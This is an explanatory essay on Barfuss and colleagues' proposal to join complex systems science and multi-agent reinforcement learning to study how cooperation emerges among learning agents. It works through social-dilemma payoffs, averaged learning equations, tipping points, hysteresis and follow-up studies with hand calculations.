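# Collective Cooperative Intelligence: Complex Systems, Learning Agents and the Emergence of Cooperation

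## What the paper proposes and the two fields it joins

Collective cooperative intelligence is the ability of a group of intelligent decision-makers to act together for their common welfare. The decision-makers may be people, animals or computer programs. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) propose to study this ability by joining two fields. Complex systems science (CSS) studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of AI research in which several programs learn by trial and error from rewards in a shared environment. The paper proposes connecting the two fields with a set of equations that describe how a group of learners changes its behaviour on average.

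The article is a perspective that argues for a research programme and illustrates it with one small model. Wolfram Barfuss, who models sustainability transitions at the University of Bonn, designed and carried out the research. He wrote the paper with thirteen co-authors, including the evolutionary game theorist Christian Hilbe, the ecologist Simon Levin of Princeton, Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute, and Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) received the manuscript on 12 December 2023, accepted it on 6 May 2024 and published it on 16 June 2025, so it largely describes AI research as it stood in early 2024. It appeared in a special issue on the connection between evolutionary game theory and AI, which the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*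 (2025) introduces.

The authors' stated motive is sustainability. Individuals can profit from depleting shared resources such as fisheries, the atmosphere and biodiversity, and the authors put public infrastructure, education and healthcare in the same class. They use learning algorithms to model how people and other intelligent actors adapt. They also treat AI systems as actors whose cooperation they want to understand and improve. They mention large language models only briefly, as a new way to investigate groups of humans and machines.

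### The dilemma and four obstacles

The standard introduction to the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. It has four possible payoffs: the reward R for mutual cooperation, the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector, and the punishment P for mutual defection. These must satisfy T > R > P > S. The table gives one player's payoffs, using the values from McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021).

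| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) extends the idea to larger groups using Dawes's definition of a social dilemma, in which the payoff is higher when all cooperate than when all defect, yet any cooperator could earn more by defecting, whatever the others do.

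There are two established ways to get the players to cooperate. The first is for an outside authority to change the payoffs. For example, a fine of 3 on every defection would turn the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, making cooperation the better choice in both columns. The second is for players who meet repeatedly to punish defection themselves. Tit-for-tat does this by copying the partner's previous move, so a partner who defects gets 5 once and then faces defection in return. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), simple reciprocating strategies outperformed both unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in Axelrod and Hamilton's tournaments.

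Barfuss and colleagues name four obstacles that these remedies do not remove. The most familiar is group size. No single authority can enforce a climate agreement on the whole world, and reciprocity is hard to sustain among many mostly anonymous participants because players cannot retaliate against defectors they cannot identify.

Individuals are complicated too. They plan ahead, guess at one another's intentions and differ in needs and preferences, and nobody knows which of these traits reliably help cooperation. Some evidence on guessing intentions comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025). In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, they built an agent that cooperates with others if it infers that they are like itself, and cooperation emerged in their evolutionary simulations.

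The environment is another obstacle because it changes with what people do. A fish stock may shrink gradually or collapse at once, and the damage may show only long after the catch. The last obstacle is the path to cooperation. A society that has to cut emissions within decades needs to know how long it will take to reach cooperation, at what point the change becomes possible, and how large a shock the arrangement would survive. A model can show that cooperation is stable once reached without answering these questions.

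### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a formal version of trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes the new state. The agent's strategy, called a policy in machine learning, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting these probabilities to collect more reward over time.

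In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two such agents collect apples on a grid in a game called Gathering. The state consists of the positions of the agents and apples, but each agent sees only the area around itself. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a delay. An agent hit twice by the beam is removed from the game for a while. The shooter gets no direct reward for this, but it can collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

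How much a distant apple counts depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99, at which an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. At γ = 0.9 the same apple would be worth less than 0.00003.

Agents cannot compute this sum in advance because they do not know how the environment works. They keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state and correct it as they go. Suppose an agent values an action at 2, takes it, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose best action it values at 3. With γ = 0.9, the agent's estimate from this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The difference from its old estimate, 1.7, is the reward-prediction error. The agent then moves its old estimate by a fraction of this error, called the learning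 rate. At a rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 2.17. The agent favours actions with high estimates and occasionally tries others in case they turn out better. Barfuss notes that dopamine carries a similar error signal in the brain, which makes the method a candidate model of living learners as well as machines.

With several learners, each agent's environment includes the others, whose behaviour shifts as they learn, so an action that once earned high rewards may stop doing so. In the game Gathering, after 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. The game's rules don't define firing as defection. Leibo and colleagues took aggressive and peaceful strategies from these training runs, matched them against one another, and found that the resulting rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma.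 They call this kind of environment a sequential social dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the dilemma as "not assumed but measured". Cooperation in such an environment is a property of a whole course of behaviour.

### Understanding first or improving first

In a typical CSS model, the modeller supplies an action called "cooperate", whereas agents in a typical MARL simulation have to discover what cooperation consists of. Barfuss and colleagues also list several other differences, beginning with the order in which the two fields pursue their aims.

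| | CSS | MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Understand cooperation, then improve it | Improve cooperation, then understand it |
| Environment | Few dimensions | Many dimensions |
| Cooperation | An action on offer | A behaviour to learn |
| Criteria of success | Level of cooperation; a simple and plausible mechanism | Total welfare; algorithms that scale up and cope with new situations |
| Methods | Dynamics and mathematical analysis | Algorithm design and simulation |
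| Strengths | Explainable results, little computing | Diverse agents, large environments |

Evolutionary game theory, which belongs to CSS, shows the benefit of simple models. Its most common model has a large population whose members meet at random, play a game such as the one above, and copy those who earn more. An equation tracks the share of cooperators, and a researcher can often derive the exact condition under which that share grows. But this simplicity depends on restrictive assumptions. Copying the successful makes sense if everybody wants the same things, has the same options and can see what others do and earn, which hardly describes a trawler company and a village fisher on the same coast. García and Traulsen (2025), who work in the field, point out another weakness in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. Modellers usually choose the few competing strategies by hand,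 and when there is noise and more than one equilibrium, a different choice can change the outcome considerably.

With multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), researchers don't have to choose the agents' strategies in advance, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has eight actions, two agents have 64 joint actions and ten have more than a billion. Results also vary from run to run, and the many adjustable settings make it hard to tell why a group ended up cooperating.

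This complaint applies more to large simulations than to the method itself. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, applied MARL to the Sir Philip Sidney game, a biological model of honest signalling, and list interpretability as one of the advantages. In most cases their agents did not adopt the behaviour predicted by the original derivation. MARL could help CSS in this way, by checking whether a classic result still holds once the modeller stops restricting the strategies.

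Barfuss and colleagues want models that combine the two traditions, with agents that learn, as in MARL, and environments small enough to analyse, as in CSS. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) recommends the same combination for sustainability research. Its example is earlier work by Barfuss, however, so the recommendation is more a sign of interest than independent evidence that the combination works.

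### The definition

The paper builds its central term, collective cooperative intelligence, from three older ones. It takes its definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that Legg and Hutter also collected more than 70 other definitions. Collective intelligence is the intelligence of a group whose members are mostly simple, as in a swarm. Cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve cooperation in a wide range of contexts. Collective cooperative intelligence is the ability of a group of individually intelligent members to improve their common welfare by "solving or identifying problems posed by the environment".

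The background to the cooperative part is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), in which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues observed that machine learning had concentrated on contests such as chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. They urged work on situations of mixed motives. They also distinguished the perspective of an individual who tries to cooperate well with others from that of a planner who wants a whole population to do well. Barfuss and colleagues take a perspective close to the planner's, whose problem Dafoe and colleagues likened to statistical physics because it concerns the equilibria that emerge from many interactions and the nudges that would shift them.

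Their definition doesn't specify how to measure "common welfare". MARL researchers often add up everyone's rewards, as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) does. Barfuss uses a stricter standard in the supplement, where cooperation must lead the group to an outcome that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and that no one who gains could have forced alone. These two standards can give different results, and either can differ from a measure of how often agents cooperate.

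### What counts as cooperation

If T in the first table rises from 5 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. But two players who take turns cooperating, one in even rounds and the other in odd rounds, now each earn 8 and 0 alternately. They average 4 per round instead of the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. Taking turns earns more than constant cooperation whenever R < (S + T)/2. Barfuss uses this case to warn that "cooperation" has no single meaning. The players must coordinate to reach the better outcome, yet each chooses the action called "cooperate" only half the time, so a researcher who measured success by the frequency of that action would wrongly rank constant cooperation above taking turns.

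Adding up rewards has a different problem, because the total doesn't distinguish exploitation from turn-taking. If one player exploits the other in every round, the total is 8 per round, the same as under turn-taking and more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The player who gives way first in turn-taking also needs some patience. With discounting, that player's weighted average reward is 8γ/(1 + γ), which exceeds the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation only when γ is above 0.6.

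Self-interested learners can find such arrangements. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 of them in a similar game (R = 3, S = −1, T = 9, P = 0). Learners that kept the same partner throughout mostly ended up defecting. When partners were reshuffled enough between learning steps, the population reached an average payoff of 4, the same as from taking turns.

Barfuss credits MARL researchers with understanding this point better than CSS researchers do, which is only partly right. Leibo and colleagues do define cooperation over whole strategies, but they also require 2R > T + S for a game to count as a social dilemma, which excludes every case where taking turns is better than mutual cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) keeps this condition. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* excludes the same cases by requiring that the group do better when an agent cooperates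 than when it defects.

Definitions of "social dilemma" also vary. In the stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other will. Leibo and colleagues count this as a social dilemma, but Dawes's definition excludes it because defection does not always give the higher payoff.

A dilemma can even disappear when a better option is available. Barfuss imagines a prisoner's dilemma with a third action, collecting a pot of gold, which is available to each player separately and worth more than any payoff in the table. Both players take the gold and no conflict remains, although the payoffs for cooperating and defecting still satisfy T > R > P > S. The game could still be classified as a sequential social dilemma, because the researcher chooses which strategies to compare. When peaceful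 and aggressive strategies in an environment like Gathering yield prisoner's dilemma payoffs, there is a conflict between those strategies, but the measured payoffs can't establish whether the agents have a third option that would remove it.

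## How learning becomes a set of equations, and when two agents tip into cooperation

Learning runs differ by chance in which actions an agent tries, what the other agents do, and how the environment responds. Barfuss and colleagues propose equations that average out this randomness, so the same start always produces the same path. They call these equations collective reinforcement learning dynamics (CRLD).

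### From trial and error to an equation

The derivation begins with how an agent turns its value estimates into choices. CRLD assume a soft-max rule, under which actions with higher estimates are more likely but no action ever has zero probability:

probability of action a = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the agent's estimate for action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The intensity of choice, β, sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimates. If two actions have estimates of 3 and 2, an agent with β = 1 picks the first 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time.

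When the agent learns, it adds the reward-prediction error δ, multiplied by the learning rate α, to its estimate. The estimate is in an exponent, so adding αδ to it multiplies the action's weight by exp(αβδ). The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(αβδ), and the estimates no longer appear in the formula. Barfuss combines α and β into one effective learning rate, η = αβ.

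The next step is the one that changes the learner. A real agent gets one error at a time, for the action it has just tried. CRLD instead use the average error, written δ̄, for every action in every state at once:

X′(s, a) = X(s, a) × exp(η δ̄(s, a)) / Z(s)

X(s, a) is the agent's current probability of choosing action a in state s, X′(s, a) is its probability after the update, and Z(s) rescales the new probabilities so they sum to 1. The average covers everything that could happen next, given the environment and the other agents' current strategies. It equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. State values come from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With two states, this means solving two linear equations.

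The algorithm determines what the agent subtracts from this sum. An actor-critic learner subtracts a separate estimate of how good the state is. That estimate is the same for all actions, so it cancels when Z(s) rescales the probabilities. A SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) learner subtracts its old estimate for the action. In the averaged equations, this subtraction becomes an extra term, −(1/β) ln X(s, a), which is large when an action is rare. SARSA learners therefore keep trying every action at least occasionally, whereas actor-critic learners can come to choose one action almost always.

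Barfuss, Donges and Kurths first derived these equations for environments with several states in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018). They built on Börgers and Sarin's proof that a very simple learning rule converges to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows if the type does better than average. The actor-critic version of CRLD is exactly a discrete-time replicator equation. One agent's actions replace the types in one population, and η times an action's long-run value replaces fitness. This equivalence lets researchers apply the mathematics of evolving populations to a pair of learners who never copy each other.

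### Who would learn this way

Barfuss gives three ways to interpret an agent that knows its average error. The agent may store its experiences and learn from a very large batch of them, with the average becoming exact as the memory becomes infinite. It may act for a long time with a fixed strategy before revising it, so that acting and learning run on separate time scales. Or it may have a perfect model of the environment and of the others' current behavior. The lecture notes *Learning dynamics* (Barfuss, 2024) add a fourth interpretation, in which agents divide an investment among their options in proportion to their strategy and so sample every option at once.

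CRLD is a candidate for describing people only under the perfect-model interpretation, which assumes an odd combination of abilities. The agent knows exactly what everyone is doing now but does not anticipate that the others are learning too. None of the interpretations fits a program that updates after every step, and such programs can behave differently from the equations.

### Two agents and a fragile environment

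The paper takes its worked example from *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), where Barfuss, Donges and colleagues devised it to study collective action on climate change. Two agents share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, each can pay 5 into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.2 and the agents split it equally, so each contribution returns 3 to each of them. If both contribute, each ends up with 6 − 5 = 1. If only one contributes, that agent gets 3 − 5 = −2 and the other gets 3 without paying. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and each defection also endangers the environment.

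| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, no risk of collapse | −2, 10% risk |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 10% risk | 0, 20% risk |

If the environment collapses, both agents get −5 instead of the payoff in the table, for that step and every step until it has recovered. Recovery has a 1% chance per step whatever they do, so it takes a hundred steps on average. The agents' strategies depend only on the state of the environment and not on what the other did before, so they cannot punish each other, and any cooperation has to come from concern for the future.

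Barfuss and colleagues locate this model's tipping points by simulation. The thresholds below are exact values derived by hand from the Bellman equations, not taken from the paper.

Suppose that both agents always cooperate and one of them considers defecting. Cooperating pays 1. Defecting pays 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, or 2.2 on average, so the immediate gain is 1.2. The cost is an extra 0.1 chance of starting the next step in the degraded state. Let G be the difference in value between the two states. For two cooperators, the prosperous state pays 1 and lasts, while the degraded state pays −5 and ends with probability 0.01. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives G = 6 + 0.99γG, so G = 6/(1 − 0.99γ). Cooperation holds if the expected loss exceeds the gain:

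0.1γ × 6/(1 − 0.99γ) > 1.2, which means γ > 1.2/1.788 = 0.671

Now suppose that both always defect. Switching to cooperation changes the average immediate payoff from −1 to −2.3, a sacrifice of 1.3, and lowers the risk of collapse from 0.2 to 0.1. The prosperous state is worth less to two defectors because they soon lose it, and here G = 4/(1 − 0.79γ). Defection holds as long as the sacrifice is greater than the benefit:

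0.1γ × 4/(1 − 0.79γ) < 1.3, which means γ < 1.3/1.427 = 0.911

Below 0.671, only mutual defection is stable. Between 0.671 and 0.911, mutual cooperation is stable too, and the outcome depends on where the agents start. Above 0.911, only mutual cooperation is stable, although the one-step payoffs have not changed. The 2020 paper calls these three cases tragedy, coordination and comedy.

The general formulas in *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) give the same two thresholds for these parameters. The notes also apply rough climate time scales, in which one step is a year, collapse takes about fifty years if everyone defects, and recovery takes ten thousand. With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds rise to about 0.970 and 0.995. Cooperation could then sustain itself only if the two actors discounted the future by less than about 3% a year, and defection would stop being stable only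 below about 0.5% a year. The payoffs are illustrative, so these rates are not estimates for the real climate, but they show how patient the actors must be when the damage is slow to arrive. Under some conditions described in the 2020 paper, the dilemma remains even when the actors care strongly about the future.

### The tipping point between two outcomes

At γ = 0.75, in the middle range, an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates with a probability above 0.615, and better by defecting if the probability is lower. The agent's own strategy doesn't affect which action is better. Two agents therefore make each other more cooperative if both start above 0.615, and less cooperative if both start below it.

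The agents' behavior changes slowly at first. If both cooperate half the time, defecting gains an agent 1.25 immediately but loses it 1.122 through the extra risk of collapse, so the average error is 0.128 higher for defecting than for cooperating. One update with η = 0.1, the value used in the paper's simulations, multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(−0.0128), and the probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.497. If both agents start at 0.7 instead, defecting gains 1.23 and loses 1.334, so the probability of cooperating rises to about 0.702. After hundreds of such updates, the first pair reaches full defection and the second reaches full cooperation.

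To test mixed pairs, Barfuss and colleagues started the second agent at a cooperation probability of 0.95 and varied the first agent's. Both agents ended up defecting when the first started at 0.15 and cooperating when it started at 0.175. A finer search put the boundary between 0.1647584 and 0.1647587. The hand calculation explains the path these pairs take. The cooperative agent becomes less cooperative because its partner rarely cooperates, while the partner becomes more cooperative because it faces a cooperative agent. Their probabilities meet near 0.615, where neither action is better than the other and learning nearly stops.

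The two runs closest to the boundary seemed to settle at about 60% cooperation after about 180 updates. They stayed there for more than 200 further updates, then went to opposite extremes. Someone who stopped the experiment at update 300 would have wrongly reported that cooperation was stable in both runs. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle point, because it attracts from some directions and repels in others.

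The starting strategies that lead to a given outcome form its basin of attraction. Barfuss and colleagues propose using the size of the cooperative basin as a measure of collective intelligence. This would rate a group by how often it reaches cooperation, whereas a single training run can show only that it did so once. The measure depends on how likely each starting strategy is assumed to be. Barfuss and colleagues treat them all as equally likely, which is convenient for a simulation but hard to justify for people, whose habits already lean one way, or for AI agents with earlier training. Basin size also depends on the environment, so researchers can use it to compare two groups only if both face the same one. To avoid some of these problems, researchers could instead measure how much a new agent's strategy enlarges or shrinks the basins of a trained group's possible outcomes when the agent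 joins, which is a related suggestion.

### Raising the discount factor

To see how the basins change with patience, Barfuss and colleagues ran the equations from the same 250 random starts at each of 31 discount factors. They report that every start led to defection below γ = 0.7 and to cooperation above 0.85, while both outcomes occurred in between. The exact range with two stable outcomes is wider, from 0.671 to 0.911. The symmetric tipping points, from the same hand calculation, explain the difference.

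| Discount factor γ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping point when both agents start alike | 0.85 | 0.615 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Near either end of the range, one basin becomes so small that random starts seldom land in it. At γ = 0.90, a pair is sure to end in defection only if both agents start with less than a 4% chance of cooperating, and 250 random starts could easily include no such pair. At γ = 0.85, the threshold is 21%. Both agents should start below it in about 11 of the 250 cases, and those pairs defect. The claim that every starting point leads to cooperation when γ is above 0.85 is therefore too strong. The paper identifies the transition by a jump in the quartiles of the 250 results, which don't move until a quarter of the starts switch outcomes. The average changes smoothly, as the paper notes, because the basin grows gradually.

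A critical transition is a large change in behaviour caused by a small change in a parameter. A typical group switches suddenly from defection to cooperation as γ rises, but different groups switch at different values of γ, so across many independent groups the transition is less abrupt than the term suggests.

### Slower learning as a warning

Learning also takes longest near the transition. At γ = 0.75 it took about twice as long as at small discount factors and about ten times as long as at large ones. Physicists and ecologists call this critical slowing down, and Barfuss and colleagues suggest using it as an early-warning signal that a learning group is about to tip.

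The comparison with large discount factors exaggerates the effect. The simulated agents add up discounted rewards without rescaling them, so both the totals and the errors that drive learning grow as γ approaches 1. Between two cooperators, the advantage of cooperating is about 0.55 at γ = 0.75 and about 29 at γ = 0.99. Most of that difference comes from adding up rewards over a longer future, and it would speed up learning even without a tipping point nearby.

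A useful warning would also have to come from a group that has already settled, since that is the group someone wants to protect. In the exact equations, when two cooperators stray slightly, their deviation shrinks by about 5% per update at γ = 0.75, by less than 2% at γ = 0.70, and not at all at γ = 0.671. Recovery from small disturbances therefore slows well before cooperation breaks down, which suggests measuring recovery speed. But the averaged equations contain no random disturbances, so they don't show whether anyone could detect this slowing among the fluctuations of real learners.

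### Why the way back differs from the way there

In the simulations so far, each group learned under a fixed discount factor γ. Barfuss and colleagues also varied γ while one group kept learning. They raised it from 0.6 to about 0.9 in steps of 0.005, allowing up to 2,500 updates at each value, and then lowered it the same way. The agents kept defecting until γ reached about 0.83 and then switched to cooperation. As γ fell, they kept cooperating until about 0.71, which the paper rounds to 0.7. Between these values, the same agents in the same environment cooperated or defected depending on where γ had been before, an effect called hysteresis.

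Here too the switches fall inside the exact range of 0.671 to 0.911, but for a different reason. The sweep used SARSA learners, which keep trying both actions. Actor-critic learners would have become so certain of one action that they could hardly respond when γ changed, because their update multiplies the old probability, so a probability close to zero stays close to zero. Two SARSA learners that mostly defect still cooperate now and then, which makes cooperation more attractive to both and lets them escape defection before γ reaches 0.911. As γ falls, occasional defections weaken cooperation in the same way. Solving the SARSA equations with the paper's settings gives two stable outcomes only when γ is between about 0.71 and 0.83, which agrees with the simulation.

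The width of that gap depends on how much the agents explore. Barfuss set β to 60 by trial and error, and a lower value would increase exploration and narrow the gap. The model therefore supports the claim that learners can show hysteresis, but the figures 0.71 and 0.83 apply only to this example.

Barfuss and colleagues interpret hysteresis as a form of collective memory. At γ = 0.75, whether the pair cooperates depends on whether γ was last high or low, although neither agent stores that history. They suggest that engineers could use the effect in training, so that agents might learn to cooperate in one set of environments and keep the skill when the environments change. The same mechanism can preserve defection. In the example, a defecting pair keeps defecting when γ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although a pair that was already cooperating would continue to cooperate at 0.8. Raising γ temporarily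 to 0.85 would be enough to make the defectors cooperate, and they would keep cooperating after γ returned to 0.8.

The two-state environment always settled into a fixed outcome in the trials, but CRLD does not always settle. When Barfuss applied the equations to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember the previous round, with γ = 0.99, three of 500 random starts had not settled after 2,500 updates. Cyclic and chaotic learning paths had already appeared in the 2018 derivation. On the chaotic paths, tiny differences at the start make the later course unpredictable, even though the equations contain no randomness.

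## Whether the equations hold for real learners, larger groups and richer settings

Barfuss and colleagues conclude that the tipping and hysteresis in their two-agent example are "highly likely" to occur in large MARL simulations. This assumes that both still occur when agents learn from single experiences, when chance affects what they learn, and when there are many agents or a complicated environment. Later work has examined these conditions, mostly one at a time.

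### Learners that update one action at a time

CRLD update all actions at once, which ordinary Q-learning does not. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) used a very small setting to test whether this difference matters. Two Q-learners with the soft-max rule repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) without remembering earlier rounds. The learning rate was 0.01 and β was 1.

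For this game, the earlier equations predict that both agents settle within a few hundred steps at a cooperation probability of about 0.227. The discount factor γ does not affect this prediction, because the game returns to the same state after every round whatever the agents do. With the real algorithm at γ = 0.8, however, a pair that started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 seemed to learn mutual cooperation and kept it up for about two million steps. Then one agent began to defect almost always, and eventually both began to oscillate permanently.

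Cooperation lasted so long because the agents hardly ever tried defecting. At γ = 0.8, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and defecting once against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. Suppose an agent has learned to value cooperation at 15 but still values defection at 2. It then defects about once in 440,000 steps, and each time it corrects its estimate for defection by only 1% of the error. The cooperation is metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not permanently. When Goll and colleagues started the agents with estimates around 25, higher than they could ever earn on average, the long cooperative phase did not occur.

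Goll and colleagues corrected the equations by weighting each action's update by X(a), the probability that the agent takes that action:

Q′(a) = Q(a) + α X(a) × (expected reward + γ max Q − Q(a))

The corrected equations have the same resting point, 0.227, but with these settings it is stable only when γ is below about 0.75. Above that, even the smallest difference between the agents leads to lasting oscillation. When one agent starts to cooperate more, both actions become more valuable for the other agent. But the other agent defects more often than it cooperates, so it learns the increased value of defection first. It stops cooperating, which lowers the first agent's rewards, and the roles then reverse.

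These results do not undermine the tipping example for the learners it describes. Barfuss had earlier found good agreement between the equations and learners that average over batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Designers can also change the algorithm to fit the equations, as Kaisers and Tuyls did in 2010 by raising the learning rate for rarely chosen actions. Patient agents in the tipping example also gain by cooperating, because defection endangers the environment, whereas in the game that Goll and colleagues studied, defection always brings a higher reward, so the cooperation was an error that the agents were slow to correct.

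The results undermine any direct extension of CRLD to programs that learn after every step. A higher discount factor made cooperation stable in the tipping example, but here it prevented learning from settling. Goll and colleagues expect similar behaviour in two-state environments where transitions are very rare, although their corrected equations cover only one state. They also recommend tracking all of an agent's estimates, not just its behaviour, because a slow drift in the estimated value of an untried action can be a sign that apparent cooperation will not last.

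### Agents that remember the last round

Memory can make cooperation profitable in a repeated game, because agents can respond to defection. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed when this is enough for learners to cooperate. They proved that a set of strategies is stable if, in every situation, each action it prescribes has a strictly higher long-run value than the alternatives. The criterion applies to actor-critic learning and to Q-learning with ε-greedy choice, in which an agent takes its highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random.

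Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c = 1 and gives its partner b = 3. Each agent then gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3. Under Grim Trigger, agents cooperate only if both cooperated in the last round. An agent that defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is better if 2/(1 − γ) > 3, which means γ > 1/3. Under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, agents cooperate if both did the same thing in the last round. A defector gets 3, then 0 in the next round when both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Only two rounds differ, so cooperation is better if 2 + 2γ > 3, or γ > 1/2. Cooperation requires more patience under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift because the punishment is shorter.

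Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for these learners at any discount factor. If an agent cooperated and its tit-for-tat partner defected, the partner will cooperate next. Retaliating, as tit-for-tat prescribes, then earns the agent 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, while forgiving earns it 2 in every round. Forgiving is better when γ is above 1/3, and below 1/3 the agent does better to defect all the time. A strategy can therefore do well in a tournament between fixed strategies even if learners don't settle on it.

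These thresholds apply to agents that rarely explore. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) derives conditions that include exploration, for a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0 and variable T and S. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the formula for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift requires a discount factor γ above 0.50 if exploration is negligible, 0.60 if the exploration rate ε is 0.1, and 0.73 if ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.35, no discount factor is high enough. Grim Trigger also has an upper limit on γ, about 0.90 at ε = 0.1. Above that limit, a patient agent gains by cooperating even after cooperation has broken down, because its partner might cooperate by accident.

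Geng and colleagues also found a false form of cooperation in the one-shot game, where defection always has the higher payoff. Two identical ε-greedy learners that start with optimistic estimates can stay near a point where both actions seem equally good, and cooperate more often than not. This happens only if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.42 in the example. Like the two million steps of cooperation above, this cooperation depends on agents exploring too little to learn that defection has the higher payoff.

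### How random fluctuations help

A stable strategy is of little use if learners seldom reach it. Barfuss and Meylahn ran averaged equations for their repeated game from 250 random starts at each of many settings. At the best settings, 40–50% of the starts led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the only one of the three stable strategies that restores cooperation after a mistake. They then simulated learners that averaged over batches of 2,048 or 4,096 steps, with 1,000 random starts for each batch size. The share that reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose above 80%.

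The simulations used a learning rate of 0.3, at which more than half of the starting points in the averaged equations led to permanent defection, so the comparison does not exaggerate the benefit of randomness. Both batch sizes are in the range where the equations had earlier agreed well with simulated learners. The equations can therefore match the typical direction of learning without matching where a group ends up. Measuring collective intelligence by the size of the cooperative basin would have put these learners at half their actual success or less.

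Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this happens because some strategies withstand fluctuations better than others. An unusual run of experience can push a pair out of permanent defection, and pairs accumulate in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift because they rarely leave it. Geng and colleagues made the idea precise for the stag hunt, in which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size B, so a batch four times as large halves them. At low exploration, the rates of leaving each outcome are roughly

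leaving defection: exp(−B(P − S)² / α(R − S)²)

leaving cooperation: exp(−B(R − T)² / α(T − P)²)

The simulations used R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1. With these payoffs, the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times the exponent for leaving defection, so fluctuations move agents almost entirely towards cooperation. But randomness doesn't favour cooperation in general. If T were 3.8 and P were 3, the exponent for leaving defection would be nine times the exponent for leaving cooperation, and the same fluctuations would lead agents into defection and keep them there.

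Geng and colleagues found that smaller batches led to cooperation sooner, but Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent pattern for batch sizes between 1,000 and 10,000. The two studies used different games and measured time in different units. Barfuss and Meylahn counted steps in the environment, so agents with larger batches also had fewer chances to update, which could obscure the effect of the fluctuations.

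### Reputation, group size and the open questions

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Geng and colleagues therefore gave agents reputations, which an agent can see with probability q before it acts. Cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one. In their model, agents always defect against partners with bad reputations and learn only how to treat the others. Cooperating with partners in good standing is stable if γq > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must exceed about 0.37.

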